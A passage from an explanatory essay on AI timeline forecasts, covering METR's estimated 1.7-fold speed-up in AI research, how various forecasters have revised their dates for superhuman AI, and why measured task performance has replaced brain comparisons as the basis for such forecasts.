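| How much extra speed-up each gain in capability brings | July or December 2027 |
| Their full model, adjusted to match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 (median) |

These dates agree more closely than independent estimates would, because the methods share assumptions and several use data from one company. The forecasts have also changed considerably from one report to the next, and could change again. According to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median forecast for AI that could replace a company's human programmers moved from late 2029 to mid-2028 in three months.

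Others have moved in the same direction but not as far. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) agrees that dates should move earlier, but Mowshowitz worries that some people now treat superintelligence in 2027 as the baseline rather than a possibility. He puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 a little below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to that existed by the end of 2028 if nobody slows down. He reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030, and that many people remain sceptical.

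### Is AI speeding up its own development?

METR's own analysis leaves room for doubt. The estimate falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included, and Bot Mutiny reports two possible reasons. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate its recent gains, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are. METR also thinks AI probably contributed less than other factors to the acceleration of late 2025. The earlier evidence from Google DeepMind and Epoch AI was also mixed.

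A 1.7-fold speed-up is possible even if AI is poor at inventing new methods. In the formula for speeding up part of a process, progress becomes 1.7 times as fast if AI makes 41% of the work almost instantaneous:

1 / (1 − 0.41) ≈ 1.7

As a rough illustration, AI could achieve this by writing code and running experiments while people still supplied all the important ideas. But the speed-up would then stay at 1.7 until AI took over some of the remaining 59%. The fast forecasts assume it soon will. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year.

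If the speed-up does feed on itself, the simplest extrapolation in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) leads to superintelligence within a year. Cotra, who now works at METR but took no part in its study, also thinks that Anthropic has already crossed its own threshold for "dramatic" acceleration, which is a doubling, plausibly due to AI, of the fastest earlier pace. Anthropic had said only that it might cross the threshold imminently. Whether the acceleration compounds depends on how much of research AI can take over, and a single year of data is too little to determine that.

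### Why current forecasts hardly use biology

To predict when superhuman AI will arrive, a forecaster needs AI's present level, the level it has to reach, and how fast it is improving. None of these depends on the rate of biological change. That rate would matter only if enhanced people had a serious chance of arriving before superhuman AI.

The brain was a more useful benchmark when AI was too weak for anyone to measure its progress towards human ability directly. In 1988 Moravec couldn't test how well a machine did research, so he compared its hardware with the brain. Forecasters can now measure performance. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) uses the length of the programming tasks that AI can complete, how much it speeds up programmers, and how much revenue it earns. Task length is the time a person would take, so it still compares AI with human work,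 but forecasters can use it without knowing how many operations a brain performs.

These measures have problems of their own. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead say it is unclear how long a task AI would have to complete before it could replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length would be enough. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues also find that the capabilities relevant to AI research are getting harder to measure. Better tests could reduce this uncertainty, but a better count of the brain's operations would not, because it couldn't show whether AI research is now going 1.4 or 1.9 times as fast as before.
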